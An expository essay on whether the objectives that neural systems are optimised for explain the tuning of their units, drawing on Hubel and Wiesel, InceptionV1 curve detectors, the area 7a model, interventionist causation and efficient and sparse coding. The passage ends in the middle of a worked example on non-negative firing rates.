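# Do task objectives explain neural tuning? How far the goal a system is optimised for accounts for the responses of its units

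## Tuning, objectives and the parts of a learning system

Neural tuning is how a neuron's activity depends on some property of the world, such as the angle of an edge, the identity of a face or the animal's position in a room. Artificial neural networks are computer programs made of many simple connected elements, some of which have similar selectivity. A unit is a single neuron or network element whose activity a researcher can measure.

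A common explanation of a unit's tuning is the goal of the system it belongs to. On this view, evolution, development or training adjusted the whole system until it did something well, such as recognising objects or predicting the next input, and single units became selective in the process. The objective is the quantity that this adjustment raises or lowers. A unit's responses also depend on the wiring, the inputs, penalties on activity and the adjustment procedure, so these factors offer alternative explanations of its tuning.

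### Measuring a tuning curve

The classic case comes from the cat's visual cortex. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from single neurons in anaesthetised cats while shining shapes of light into the animals' eyes. One neuron fired weakly when a one-degree spot fell on the centre of its receptive field, the patch of retina where light can alter the neuron's firing. An eight-degree spot, which covered the whole field, had no effect. A slit measuring one degree by eight drove the neuron strongly when vertical and not at all when horizontal. As the slit turned towards the vertical, responses appeared and rose quickly to a maximum.

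A tuning curve is a plot of this kind of result, with the property of the stimulus along one axis and the unit's average activity along the other. The measurement is now routine. *FocusStack and StimServer*, a description of software for such experiments, gives a protocol for the mouse: striped patterns drift across a screen in 16 directions, for two seconds each, in random order, five times over, and the experimenter averages the five responses to each direction. Researchers often fit a smooth curve to the averages. In *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* the curve has the form

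R(θ) = A · exp(k[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1]) + B

where R is the response to orientation θ, θ₀ is the preferred orientation, B is the baseline activity, A is the height of the peak above the baseline, and a larger k makes the peak narrower. The 2 is there because a line turned through 180 degrees looks the same as before. The fit was good for most units, with a median r² of 0.93.

The same method works on artificial units. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories through a series of layers. Unit 379 in layer 3b responds to curves of one orientation. It outputs the weighted sum of signals from the preceding layer, or zero if that sum is negative. Across a large set of photographs, its output was above zero in only 11% of cases. When the experimenters showed it artificial curves of varying orientation and radius,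 the most effective ones raised its output up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and the response fell as the curve rotated. Ten such units in the layer together cover most orientations, with some gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found detectors for the missing orientations in patterns of activity spread over several units, so not every selective response belongs to a single unit.

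Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, call the tuning curve a descriptive tool and warn against mistaking it for a mechanism. Besides the stimulus itself, a neuron's activity depends on what came before the stimulus, what surrounds it, attention and the state of the rest of the network. A curve plotted against orientation averages over all of these.

### What, how and why

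A tuning curve shows what a unit responds to. How the circuit produces that response and why the unit has that response rather than another are two further, separate questions.

Hubel and Wiesel had a good answer to the "how" question for their neuron, at least at the level of its receptive field. Light excited the neuron in an upright central strip and inhibited it in the flanks on either side. An upright slit fills the strip and misses the flanks, while a horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancel. This doesn't explain why a cat should have such a neuron.

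In artificial networks, researchers can read the mechanism directly from the connection strengths, or weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen InceptionV1 units that respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and coarse texture on the other, such as where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background. Their weights connect them to two groups of earlier units, one responsive to fine texture and one to coarse, on opposite sides of the field. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers used the algorithm they found in the curve detectors' weights to build a small network by hand. Its units respond to artificial curves much as the original detectors do.

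The hand-built network shows that how a unit detects curves and why it does so are separate questions. Its units share their tuning and the core of their mechanism with those of InceptionV1. The hand-built units detect curves because someone designed them to. As Cammarata and colleagues point out, InceptionV1 was trained only to categorise photographs, a task many steps removed from curves, and its detectors "fell out of gradient descent".

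Explanations by objective address why units respond as they do. A normative model explains a response by showing that it is the best solution to a stated problem. In the version that Kriegeskorte and Wei review, the theorist specifies how often each stimulus occurs, what form the neural code may take and how noisy it is, then computes the tuning curves that carry the most information about the stimulus. If the computed curves match the measured ones, the function of conveying information may explain the tuning. A match shows that the response would serve this purpose well but leaves open whether the purpose produced it.

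### The parts that shape a unit

Five parts of a learning system can each affect the tuning of its units.

- The objective is the quantity that optimisation raises or lowers. In training a network it usually measures error, and goes by the name of loss or cost function.
- A constraint is a limit or cost added to the objective, such as a ban on negative firing rates or a price on activity.
- The architecture is the layout in place before learning: how many units there are, which connect to which, and how each turns its summed input into an output.
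- The input data are the examples the system meets, including how often it meets each one and in what form.
- The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights.

The most common learning rule for artificial networks is gradient descent. It repeats one small step for every weight:

change in weight = − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. If adding 0.001 to a weight raises the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the rule then lowers the weight by 0.02, which reduces the loss by about 0.04. If the slope is negative, the rule raises the weight. Changing each weight in turn and measuring the loss would give the slopes, but this is far too slow in a large network. Backpropagation computes them all together by working backwards from the error at the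 output through the layers.

The slope of the loss depends on nearly every part of the learning system, not only the objective. The training examples determine which errors occur, the architecture determines how each weight affects the output, and any penalty on activity adds its own slope to the total. A unit's tuning is the accumulated result of many weight updates from some starting point.

A network from the 1980s is small enough to show the parts separately. Andersen and Zipser (1988) used it in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* to understand neurons in area 7a, a region of the monkey's parietal cortex. These neurons respond to light at particular places on the retina, but the strength of the response depends on where the eyes are pointing. The experimenters had a monkey look at nine points in turn and each time flashed a light at the same place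 on its retina. One cell responded well when the animal looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. The firing rate A was roughly the product G × W, where W depends on the position of the light on the retina and G, the gain, depends on the position of the eyes. For many cells, the gain plotted against eye position was close to a tilted plane.

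Retinal position and eye position together fix where an object lies relative to the head, which an animal needs to know to reach for it. Andersen and Zipser never found a neuron in the area that signalled this location regardless of gaze, so they trained a network to compute it. The input was a 10-by-10 grid of retinal units and four units for eye position. These fed a middle, or "hidden", layer, which fed two or four output units. The output units were trained to increase or decrease their activity steadily with the object's position relative to the head, and the loss measured the gap between actual and desired output. The network started from random weights, and backpropagation brought the error below the spacing of the retinal grid within about 1,000 trials. Although the loss did not include gain, the trained hidden units had receptive fields that stayed fixed on the retina while their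 gain changed with eye position, mostly along a tilted plane, as in the majority of the recorded neurons.

Andersen and Zipser also changed some of the parts. Replacing a linear eye-position input with a squared one made no visible difference. Other changes affected how the response to the light and the background activity without it varied with eye position. In the first version, background and response mostly rose and fell together as the eyes moved. When they fixed each unit's threshold in advance, which limited what learning could adjust, the background often hardly changed and only the response varied. They also kept the task but changed the readout target, which is the form of output that training demands, from steadily rising signals to bell-shaped fields around points in space. Background and response then varied in seemingly unrelated ways, though their sum still formed a plane.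 Area 7a contains all three patterns. Among neurons whose total activity was planar, 28% showed the first, 48% the second and 24% the third.

The architecture also accounts for some of this. Each unit passed its summed input through an S-shaped function. On the lower bend of the S, a signal from the eyes raises the background activity and multiplies the response to light. On the straight middle part, the two add. Near the ceiling, light has little further effect if the eye signal is strong. The learning rule seems to have mattered less. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan replaced backpropagation with a form of reinforcement learning, which works from a reward signal. The resulting network behaved much like the original and like the neurons.

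The model did not match all the recorded cells. About 22% of them had a gain that peaked at some eye position, which the model never produced. The most complicated receptive fields in the recordings looked more like those of the network before training, when its weights were random and had not been optimised for any objective. Few such fields remained after training.

Experimenters can rarely swap the parts of an animal's learning system this way. The main exception is the input data, because experimenters can control what a young animal sees. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* reports unusually sharp orientation tuning in cats that had worn goggles limiting the orientations they saw.

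### History of the idea

The idea that sensory neurons solve an optimisation problem grew out of information theory. In 1954 the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that much of what reaches the eye is redundant, because one part of a scene predicts its neighbours, and that perception removes some of this redundancy. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow applied this idea to neurons, which led to the theory that they convey as much information as they can within limits on their resources, known as efficient coding. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* lists these limits: a neuron has a lowest and a highest firing rate, it sends only whole impulses, noise blurs its signal, and greater fidelity takes more energy. The chapter presents such principles as stand-ins for evolutionary fitness, because it is hard to derive directly what fitness implies for neural codes.

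Efficient coding had some early successes, notably in the blowfly's eye, but theorists had to derive the best response mathematically, which nobody could do for most tasks. The area 7a model suggested that researchers could instead train a network on the task and inspect its hidden units. In *Modeling cortical computation*, Zipser recalls that these units had unexpected properties, which accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area. In the 2010s researchers used the same method with much deeper networks, training them to recognise objects and comparing their layers with the visual cortex of monkeys.

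Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, turned this practice into a general proposal about the brain. They hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that these differ between brain areas and change over development, and that the optimisation takes place within structures already suited to particular problems. The first hypothesis risks being empty, since almost any process can be described as optimising something; physicists describe moving bodies as minimising a quantity called action. Marblestone and colleagues therefore argue more specifically that the brain has machinery for credit assignment, that is, for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, even across many layers, and further machinery that determines which cost functions its networks optimise.

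They also suggest training artificial networks on various candidate cost functions and comparing the resulting tuning with that of a real circuit, as Zipser and Andersen did. Their other tests look at learning itself. If synapses follow the slope of a single cost function, their strengths should change mostly in directions that reduce it, show little tendency to circulate, and return to where they were after a small disturbance. These tests are more direct, but they were largely out of reach in 2016 because nobody could monitor enough synapses at once. Comparing tuning was feasible, and it became the usual test.

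Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues made a related case in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). Neuroscientists had long catalogued what individual neurons respond to, but Richards and colleagues doubted that this would ever explain large circuits. The designers of an artificial network specify its objective functions, learning rules and architecture, and the responses of individual units emerge from training. Richards and colleagues proposed describing brains in the same three terms, which, if it works, would replace a very long list of tuning curves with a short description.

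To explain a particular response by the objective, we need to separate the objective's effect from those of the other parts of the learning system. Even a striking resemblance between systems does not do that by itself. The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 have close counterparts in three other networks of different design, all about a third of the way from input to output, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports likely candidates in a network trained on photographs of places instead of objects. The details of the architecture are therefore unlikely to explain the detectors. But all these networks learned to classify photographs, so the detectors could come from the task, the statistics of photographs, or something that layered image networks share regardless of training. The same problem arises for any tuned unit, in a brain or a machine.

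## What it would mean for an objective to cause tuning

The claim that an objective produced a unit's tuning is a causal claim. Philosophers and statisticians often explain such claims through manipulation: X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. This view is now called interventionism, and the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed influential versions of it.

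Whether changing X shows that X causes Y depends on how we change X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause. But if an experimenter watched the air pressure and moved the needle to match, the needle and storms would still be correlated. Similarly, a useless drug can seem to work if the act of taking a pill helps patients recover. Woodward's definition of an intervention on X therefore requires that the intervention alone determines X, affects Y only through X, does not result from something that affects Y by another route, and leaves Y's other causes unchanged.

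### Testing the claim in a network

For a network, the cleanest test is to change only the objective. An experimenter trains two networks with the same architecture, starting weights and learning rule, on the same examples in the same order, but with different losses. If a unit's tuning differs between the two networks, the difference in objective caused it.

It is hard to change an objective without changing anything else. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies every gradient by ten, which in plain gradient descent is the same as raising the learning rate tenfold. Training a network to output coordinates instead of categories may require a different output layer, which is part of the architecture. Researchers also tend to treat the data and the objective together as "the task". *A Goal-Driven Approach to Systems Neuroscience* (Nayebi, 2022) separates them, because a network trained only on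 images of apples would probably fail on faces even with the right loss.

Comparing existing networks is a weaker test. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews such comparisons and reports that networks that perform better on their tasks generally also predict neural responses better. But the better networks may also have different architectures, more data or longer training, and any of these could improve both task performance and neural prediction.

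Whether an objective causes tuning also depends on what it is compared with. In Woodward's framework, the causal effect of X is the difference in outcome between setting X to one value and setting it to another, with the background specified. Suppose that edge detectors appear in networks trained to recognise objects and in networks trained to predict the next frame of a film, but not in untrained networks. Then training caused the edge detectors, but the choice between those two objectives made no difference to whether they appeared.

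A complementary test keeps the objective and varies everything else. If the tuning remains, the objective is still not the only possible cause, as with the high-low frequency detectors. The objective could also be a cause even if the tuning disappears, because a cause may need particular conditions to have its effect.

### From the loss to the unit

A causal claim is also more convincing if we can trace the route from cause to effect. In a trained network we can. A common loss for sorting images is the cross-entropy:

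L = − Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to category i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others.

Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a cat and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to cat and 0.4 to dog. The loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. With the standard formula for turning output signals into probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to each output signal is the assigned probability minus the correct one: −0.4 for cat and +0.4 for dog. Suppose also that a hidden unit has a weight of 0.5 to the cat output and −0.5 to the dog output. The slope for its activity is (−0.4 × 0.5) + (0.4 × −0.5) = −0.4, so more activity in this unit would lower the loss. If an incoming connection carries a signal of 2 while the unit is active, the slope for that connection's weight is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, training raises the weight by 0.008,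 and the unit will respond slightly more to whatever feature that connection signals. Over many photographs, these changes build up the unit's tuning.

Deleting the code that computes the loss after training has finished does not change how any unit responds to any image. On Woodward's account, X is a direct cause of Y only if changing X changes Y while interventions hold all the other variables fixed. Changing the loss while the weights are fixed has no effect on the responses, so the loss is an indirect cause that acted through the weights during training. The present image and the weights explain why a unit is active now, and the loss helps to explain why the weights have the values they do. The loss continues to affect the network only if the network goes on learning.

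### What an objective could be in a brain

The cross-entropy loss needs a correct label for every image, and Nayebi thinks a real neural circuit is unlikely to use it. He treats it as a proxy for objectives that an animal could use without labels. This leaves open what in a brain would correspond to the loss.

An objective could be present as a signal that reaches and changes synapses, such as a reward or movement-error signal. Experimenters could then block or alter the signal and see whether tuning changes.

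The objective could also lie in past natural selection. If animals with certain visual neurons left more offspring, the genes behind those neurons spread, without any cell computing the quantity that selection favoured. Interventionism does not require that anyone be able to rerun primate evolution under different pressures. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can alter it, and we can use Newtonian theory to predict reliably what would happen if it changed. We have no comparably exact theory of how selection shapes neurons.

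Researchers instead use trained networks as stand-ins for brains, with the loss in place of an evolutionary goal. Peter Menzies and Huw Price relied on stand-ins in much the same way in an older manipulability theory of causation. They argued that we can call friction between continental plates a cause of earthquakes because seismologists can manipulate artificial models of the plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a model may look like the real thing but omit processes that matter at full size. The relevant resemblance is that the same causes operate in both, and whether they do in networks and brains is in dispute.

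Finally, the objective may exist only in a theorist's description. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the condition under which a small set of weight changes lowers a loss L:

Σ (slope of L for each weight × change in that weight) < 0

A synapse could follow a simple rule based on the activity of the two neurons it joins, and the resulting changes could satisfy this inequality for some L that no part of the brain computes or transmits. L would then summarise what the rule achieves. An experimenter could change the rule but would have no separate objective to change.

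### Hard tasks as constraints

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) give the main philosophical defence of explaining neurons by objectives. They accept that a deep network may never reduce to a short formula, but argue that we can still understand it through the constraints that shaped it. They picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a system's parameters and the height is its performance. If there is only one peak, any system that performs well must have the features found there, and the goal explains those features. If there are many peaks far apart, the features of any one system depend mostly on accidents of its history.

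Cao and Yamins think that object recognition in primates is close to the single-peak case. Networks trained only to label photographs, without neural data, predicted responses in several areas of the monkey's visual cortex. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area predicted them less accurately. Cao and Yamins compare this evidence to the X-ray photographs that supported the double helix, because the pattern of spots in those photographs would have been unlikely if DNA had a very different structure.

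The comparison assumes that a network with the wrong goal would be unlikely to predict neural responses well. The controls that Cao and Yamins list don't include the same network trained on the same photographs for a different goal, so they are good evidence that training matters but weaker evidence that this particular objective does.

Cao and Yamins's more general claim, the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, and that any two of those solutions are more likely to be alike. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort natural photographs into a thousand categories. Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. This makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B, and Cao and Yamins readily call the principle a tautology.

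Applying it to brains requires further premises, which could be false. The animal and the network must have the same goal, or very similar ones, and broadly similar architectures. The goal must be hard for systems of that kind. The need to perform well must have limited the animal's options more than the accidents of ancestry did. Spare capacity allows more solutions, so Cao and Yamins expect the approach to work best with networks just large enough for the task. They also recommend that neuroscientists study difficult, natural tasks, because a simplified task admits solutions that the brain doesn't use.

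The informal argument has a gap, because having fewer solutions does not guarantee that they are more alike. If a harder task eliminates eight solutions out of ten, the remaining two could be the least similar pair. Yamins and Nayebi close part of this gap with a proof. They distinguish two kinds of match between networks. In weak alignment, weighted sums of one layer's units, plus constants, reproduce the other layer's activity, so the individual units may be quite different. In strong alignment, each unit has a counterpart with the same tuning, apart from a possible change of scale.

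Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. Many artificial units, like InceptionV1's curve detectors, replace a negative summed input with zero, so their response has a kink where the sum crosses zero. Weighted sums cannot erase a kink. If two networks are weakly aligned both just before this step and at the next layer's summed inputs, their kinks must coincide, and so the units that produce them must match. The theorem gives a lower bound:

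fraction of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units whose kinks a network must use to solve the task to a given accuracy. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 60 of them, at least 60% of the units have a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi use m to measure the task's difficulty.

A further theorem extends the match backwards from the last layer to earlier ones. It applies to minimal networks, in which no unit is redundant, and holds for all but a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal and whether learning tends to avoid the exceptional settings. The theorem also assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at the last layer, which equal scores on a task do not guarantee.

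Good performance also constrains a system's internal distinctions only where the task tests them. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives this from simple bets. Suppose one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent whose success rate is 95% of the best possible chooses the worse option only 7.5% of the time. To do so well across many situations, it must internally distinguish those that call for different choices, but it need not distinguish situations whose differences never affect a bet. Under further assumptions about minimality, two nearly optimal agents must draw the same distinctions, but their internal states can still differ by a reversible recoding, which could give every unit a different tuning.

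To show that an objective causes tuning, we need to know whether networks trained for different objectives differ, as well as whether solutions to the same task are similar. If networks become similar despite having different objectives, changing the objective may not change the tuning. Yamins and Nayebi discuss evidence that networks trained on images and networks trained on text have representations that partly agree, although they expect solutions to the same task to agree much more.

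### By-products

In 1979 the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use for each. Their example was the tapering triangular spaces between arches that support a dome. These spaces are a by-product of setting a dome on arches, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders had made them for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists often made the same mistake by assuming that a trait arose because of its present use.

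Tuning could be a by-product in two ways. First, the architecture alone could produce it. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with good architectures often predict neural responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. The most complicated receptive fields in area 7a also resembled those of Andersen and Zipser's untrained network. Second, training could produce tuning that has no use. Changing the loss would then alter the tuning, so the objective would still be a cause of it, but not because the tuning helps the network meet the objective.

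Silencing a unit and measuring the loss can test whether the unit helps with the task, but other units in the network may compensate and hide its contribution. Similarly, a geneticist who disables a gene may see no change because a second gene takes over, and must then disable the second gene before testing the first.

Cao and Yamins concede much of the objection. They say that chance, rigid development or ancestry may explain many features of the brain, and that in those cases we should not expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain. They expect a resemblance when only one evolutionary path could lead to a solution, or when distant lineages evolve the same solution, as several did with fins. They assume strong selection as a working method, which they call "methodological adaptationism". This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but someone who explains a particular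 neuron's tuning by a task objective still has to show that selection for the task, and not history, fixed that tuning.

### Whether optimality explanations are causal

A different objection is that showing a response to be optimal may not be a causal explanation at all. The standard example in this debate is Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies, which Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, discusses at length. Male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. Longer copulation fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but takes time from finding other females. Parker measured an average of 156 minutes for searching and guarding, so the best copulation time c is the one that maximises

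eggs fertilised in time c / (156 + c)

The answer was 41 minutes, fairly close to the observed figure.

Steven Orzack, Elliott Sober and Angela Potochnik regard such a model as a causal explanation that includes natural selection and leaves out other causes, such as genetics. Lewontin had called optimality models a shortcut that genetic models would eventually replace. Potochnik (2007) replied in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality* that they have a permanent place, because in some contexts they explain best. Rice thinks optimality models are not causal explanations, because the model describes no step in the flies' evolution and explains by means of a trade-off, which is neither an event nor a process. It also relies on assumptions that are false of any real population, such as infinite size.

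The same dispute occurs in neuroscience, where Chirimuuta (2018), in *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience*, argues that some efficient coding explanations are non-causal. The philosopher Ross describes optimality explanations as having a mathematical part and a causal part, which seems the most useful approach for tuning. For example, some cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. Prime numbers share few multiples with smaller numbers, so it follows mathematically that these cicadas meet fewer periodic predators. The claim that selection favoured them for this reason is causal. Likewise, a theorist can prove that a certain tuning curve is best for a given objective, and no experiment could change the proof. But whether a neuron has that curve because of the objective is a causal question, to which the tests above apply.

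Rice also argues that accurate prediction is not enough for explanation, because a model can predict correctly while misrepresenting the system. Parker's model is fairly persuasive because he measured the search time and the fertilisation curve in real flies. A neural model whose objective and costs are guesses needs more support than a good fit.

### The triviality problem

If theorists can choose any objective, they can find one to fit any behaviour. Bredenberg and Savin give the extreme example of a neural system whose objective is to behave exactly as it does. This objective fits every observation, but it simplifies and predicts nothing. Bredenberg and Savin propose judging an objective by how many phenomena it explains and how simple it is.

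Researchers come close to this extreme when they train a network directly on recordings from neurons, with a loss that measures the mismatch between the network's responses and the recorded ones. Changing the recordings would change the units, so the objective passes the causal test. Yet as Nayebi (2022) points out, this replaces one circuit with another and gives no insight into why the original responds as it does. An objective can therefore cause tuning without explaining much about it. The image-classification networks that Cao and Yamins discuss largely avoid this problem, because their designers wanted to win computer vision competitions and mostly knew little neuroscience. The problem returns in a milder form when researchers compare many networks with the same recordings and propose that the brain shares the objective of the best-matching network.

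Even simple objectives can be hard to tell apart. Bredenberg and Savin show that if a set of weights minimises one loss, infinitely many other losses have the same minimum. Take a system with two weights and the losses

L₁ = (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 1)²

L₂ = (w₁ − 3)² + 5(w₂ − 1)²

The objectives L₁ and L₂ are both lowest at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, so we can't tell from the finished system which one it was trained on. We might be able to tell from its training history, because gradient descent takes a different path to the minimum under each objective. When both weights start at zero, w₁ changes three times as fast as w₂ under L₁, while w₂ changes faster under L₂. A new constraint can also distinguish the objectives. Adding a penalty of w₂² to each lowers the best value of w₂ to 0.5 under L₁ but only to about 0.83 under L₂.

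## How objectives, costs and data together determine a tuning curve

In a few simple cases, we can calculate which tuning curve best meets a given objective, then change the objective, the costs or the data one at a time and see whether the curve changes. These cases are much simpler than a brain or a deep network, but every part is explicit, so we can tell which part produced which feature of the tuning.

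### One unit with a limited range

A unit that signals one quantity s, such as the contrast of a patch of light, might have a response f(s) that rises from 0 to 1 as s increases, with a little noise of constant size σ. The density p(s) is high for common stimuli and low for rare ones. Where the curve is steep, neighbouring stimuli produce clearly different responses despite the noise. But the curve can rise by only 1 in total, so making it steeper for some stimuli makes it flatter for others.

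Suppose the objective is to convey as much information as possible about s. The information in the response is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, minus the entropy that comes from the noise. Constant noise contributes the same entropy whatever the shape of the curve, so the best curve is the one that makes the response most unpredictable. Within fixed limits, this means that every response level must occur equally often. If P(s) is the proportion of stimuli weaker than s, the solution is

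f(s) = P(s), and therefore f′(s) = p(s)

A stimulus stronger than 80% of the others produces a response of 0.8, and the slope at each stimulus is proportional to how common that stimulus is. In image processing, this operation is called histogram equalisation.

Now suppose that a later stage has to estimate s from the response, and that the objective is to minimise the average squared error. Noise of size σ in the response causes an error of about σ/f′(s) in the estimate, so the quantity to minimise is

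σ² ∫ p(s) / f′(s)² ds, with ∫ f′(s) ds = 1

At the minimum, shifting a little slope from one stimulus to another does not reduce the error. This requires p(s)/f′(s)³ to be the same everywhere, so the slope is proportional to p(s)^(1/3). A stimulus eight times as common as another gets twice the slope under this objective, but eight times the slope under the information objective. Squared error penalises large mistakes heavily, so rare stimuli get more of the range than they do under the information objective.

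If s follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the information objective gives f(s) = 1 − e^(−s), which reaches half its maximum at s = 0.69. The squared-error objective gives f(s) = 1 − e^(−s/3), which reaches half its maximum at s = 2.08. An experimenter could easily tell these curves apart, so in this case the objective affects the tuning.

Working backwards from the curve to the objective is harder. *Principles of perceptual representation* describes a family of objectives, one of which is to earn the most reward in a task that pays a fixed amount for telling two stimuli apart. The best curve for this objective also has a slope proportional to p(s), so the unit's tuning would not show whether it was optimised to convey information or to win that reward. The curve also depends on the noise. If the variance of the response grew in proportion to its mean, as it roughly does for many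 spiking neurons, the curve that conveys the most information would be P(s)². With exponential stimuli, the half-response would then fall at 1.23, more than a third of the way to the squared-error answer, even though the objective had not changed.

The classic test of histogram equalisation is Simon Laughlin's 1981 study of the blowfly. He estimated the distribution of contrast from images of the fly's natural surroundings and compared it with the responses of large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the fly's photoreceptors. The responses closely followed the cumulative distribution P(s). As *Principles of perceptual representation* points out, the prediction had no free parameters, which makes the match impressive. With constant noise, a squared-error objective would have predicted a shallower curve, so the match is evidence against some objectives, though not against every alternative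 to maximising information.

The chapter also covers a population of neurons with bell-shaped curves and a limit on their total firing. To convey the most information, the population should have more and narrower curves where stimuli are common. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common in natural images than oblique ones, and more neurons in macaque primary visual cortex prefer them. But the theory assumes the bell shape, so the objective determines only how the curves are spaced and stretched.

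### Sparse coding

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field found a way to derive the shape as well. They described each patch of a natural image as a sum of patterns, with one unit for each pattern. The activity v_d of unit d is the amount of its pattern in the patch. Both the patterns φ and the activities v come from minimising

Σₙ (sₙ − Σ_d φ_dn v_d)² + λ Σ_d |v_d|

where sₙ is the brightness of pixel n. The first sum measures how badly the patterns reconstruct the patch. The second is a sparsity cost, which puts a price on activity, and λ sets how high the price is. The resulting units respond to small edges of particular orientations and widths, much like the simple cells of the primary visual cortex.

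Reconstruction alone would not produce edge-like units. If one set of patterns reconstructs the images, we can mix the patterns together and undo the mixing in the activities, and the reconstruction stays the same. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, describe this as a general problem with splitting data into two factors, which is why such methods need a further condition such as sparsity. The sparsity cost alone would not produce edge-like units either, because it is lowest when every unit is silent. Reconstruction makes the units carry information about the image, and the sparsity cost selects among the many sets of units that carry it equally well.

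For example, suppose two patterns, A and B, don't overlap and each have length 1, and an image consists of A alone. If each of two units has its own pattern, their activities are 1 and 0, and the sparsity cost is 1. If the units instead have 45-degree blends of A and B, both activities have size 0.71, and the cost is 1.41. A cost on squared activity would not distinguish the two codes, because the squares add up to 1 in both.

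If every image contained A and B in equal amounts, the blended code would have the lower cost, 1.41 against 2. The sparsity cost therefore favours edge-like units only if edges are the components of natural images that tend to occur a few at a time. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington say that the conditions under which sparse coding yields edge-like filters are still unknown.

The sparsity term can also be read as either part of the goal or a cost of reaching it, and *Principles of perceptual representation* gives both interpretations. The term may express an assumption that only a few causes are present in a scene at once, in which case the whole formula finds the most probable causes. It may instead stand for energy. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that one spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and that the energy supply limits cortical neurons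 to an average of less than one spike per second. Both interpretations give the same equation and the same tuning, so we can't determine which is right from the edge-like units.

### Rotating a population

Blending patterns is a special case of a wider problem. Let z be the list of activities in a population, and let a readout with weights W compute the output Wz. Now apply a rotation O to the activities and the reverse rotation, Oᵀ, to the readout:

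(W Oᵀ)(O z) = W z

The output for each input stays the same, but each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones. If one unit responded to s₁ and another to s₂, a 45-degree rotation gives one unit that responds to their sum and another to their difference. An objective that depends only on the output has the same value for both pairs.

Penalising squared activity or squared weights doesn't help determine the tuning curves, because rotation leaves both totals unchanged. Rotation also preserves representational similarity, a measure of how alike a population's responses to different stimuli are, which researchers often use to compare networks with brains. So two populations can match perfectly on this measure without sharing a single tuning curve.

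However, these penalties do constrain the population as a whole. Without them, even representational similarity can be arbitrary, because adding units that are disconnected from the output changes the similarities without affecting performance. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington cite a finding by Braun and colleagues that unconstrained linear networks can compute the same function with unrelated patterns of similarity, whereas a penalty on weights leaves only one possible pattern.

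Fixing the tuning of single units as well requires a constraint that treats the units' own axes differently from other directions. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) sorts biological constraints by the ambiguity they remove. Energy costs rule out arbitrary changes of scale, such as doubling all the activities and halving the readout weights. Non-negative firing rates can rule out rotations, because a rotation may give a neuron a negative rate. Even then, two neurons could swap roles unless differences in their wiring or genetic type prevent it.

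### Non-negative firing and the price of activity

Suppose two units must encode two quantities, s₁ and s₂, so that a linear readout can recover both exactly. Both quantities have a mean of zero, but firing rates can't be negative, so each unit adds a constant offset just large enough to raise its lowest response to zero. The penalty is the mean squared activity, summed over the two units. Each unit contributes the variance of its signal plus the square of its offset.

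In one dataset, the pairs (s₁, s₂) are spread evenly over the square where both quantities lie between −1 and 1, so each quantity has a variance of 1/3. With separate tuning, the units' responses are s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, and their mean squares add up to 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 8/3. With 45-degree mixing, the signals are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Their variances are still 1/3, but they go down to −√2, so √2 must be added to each to keep the responses from going negative. This raises the total to 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 14/3.

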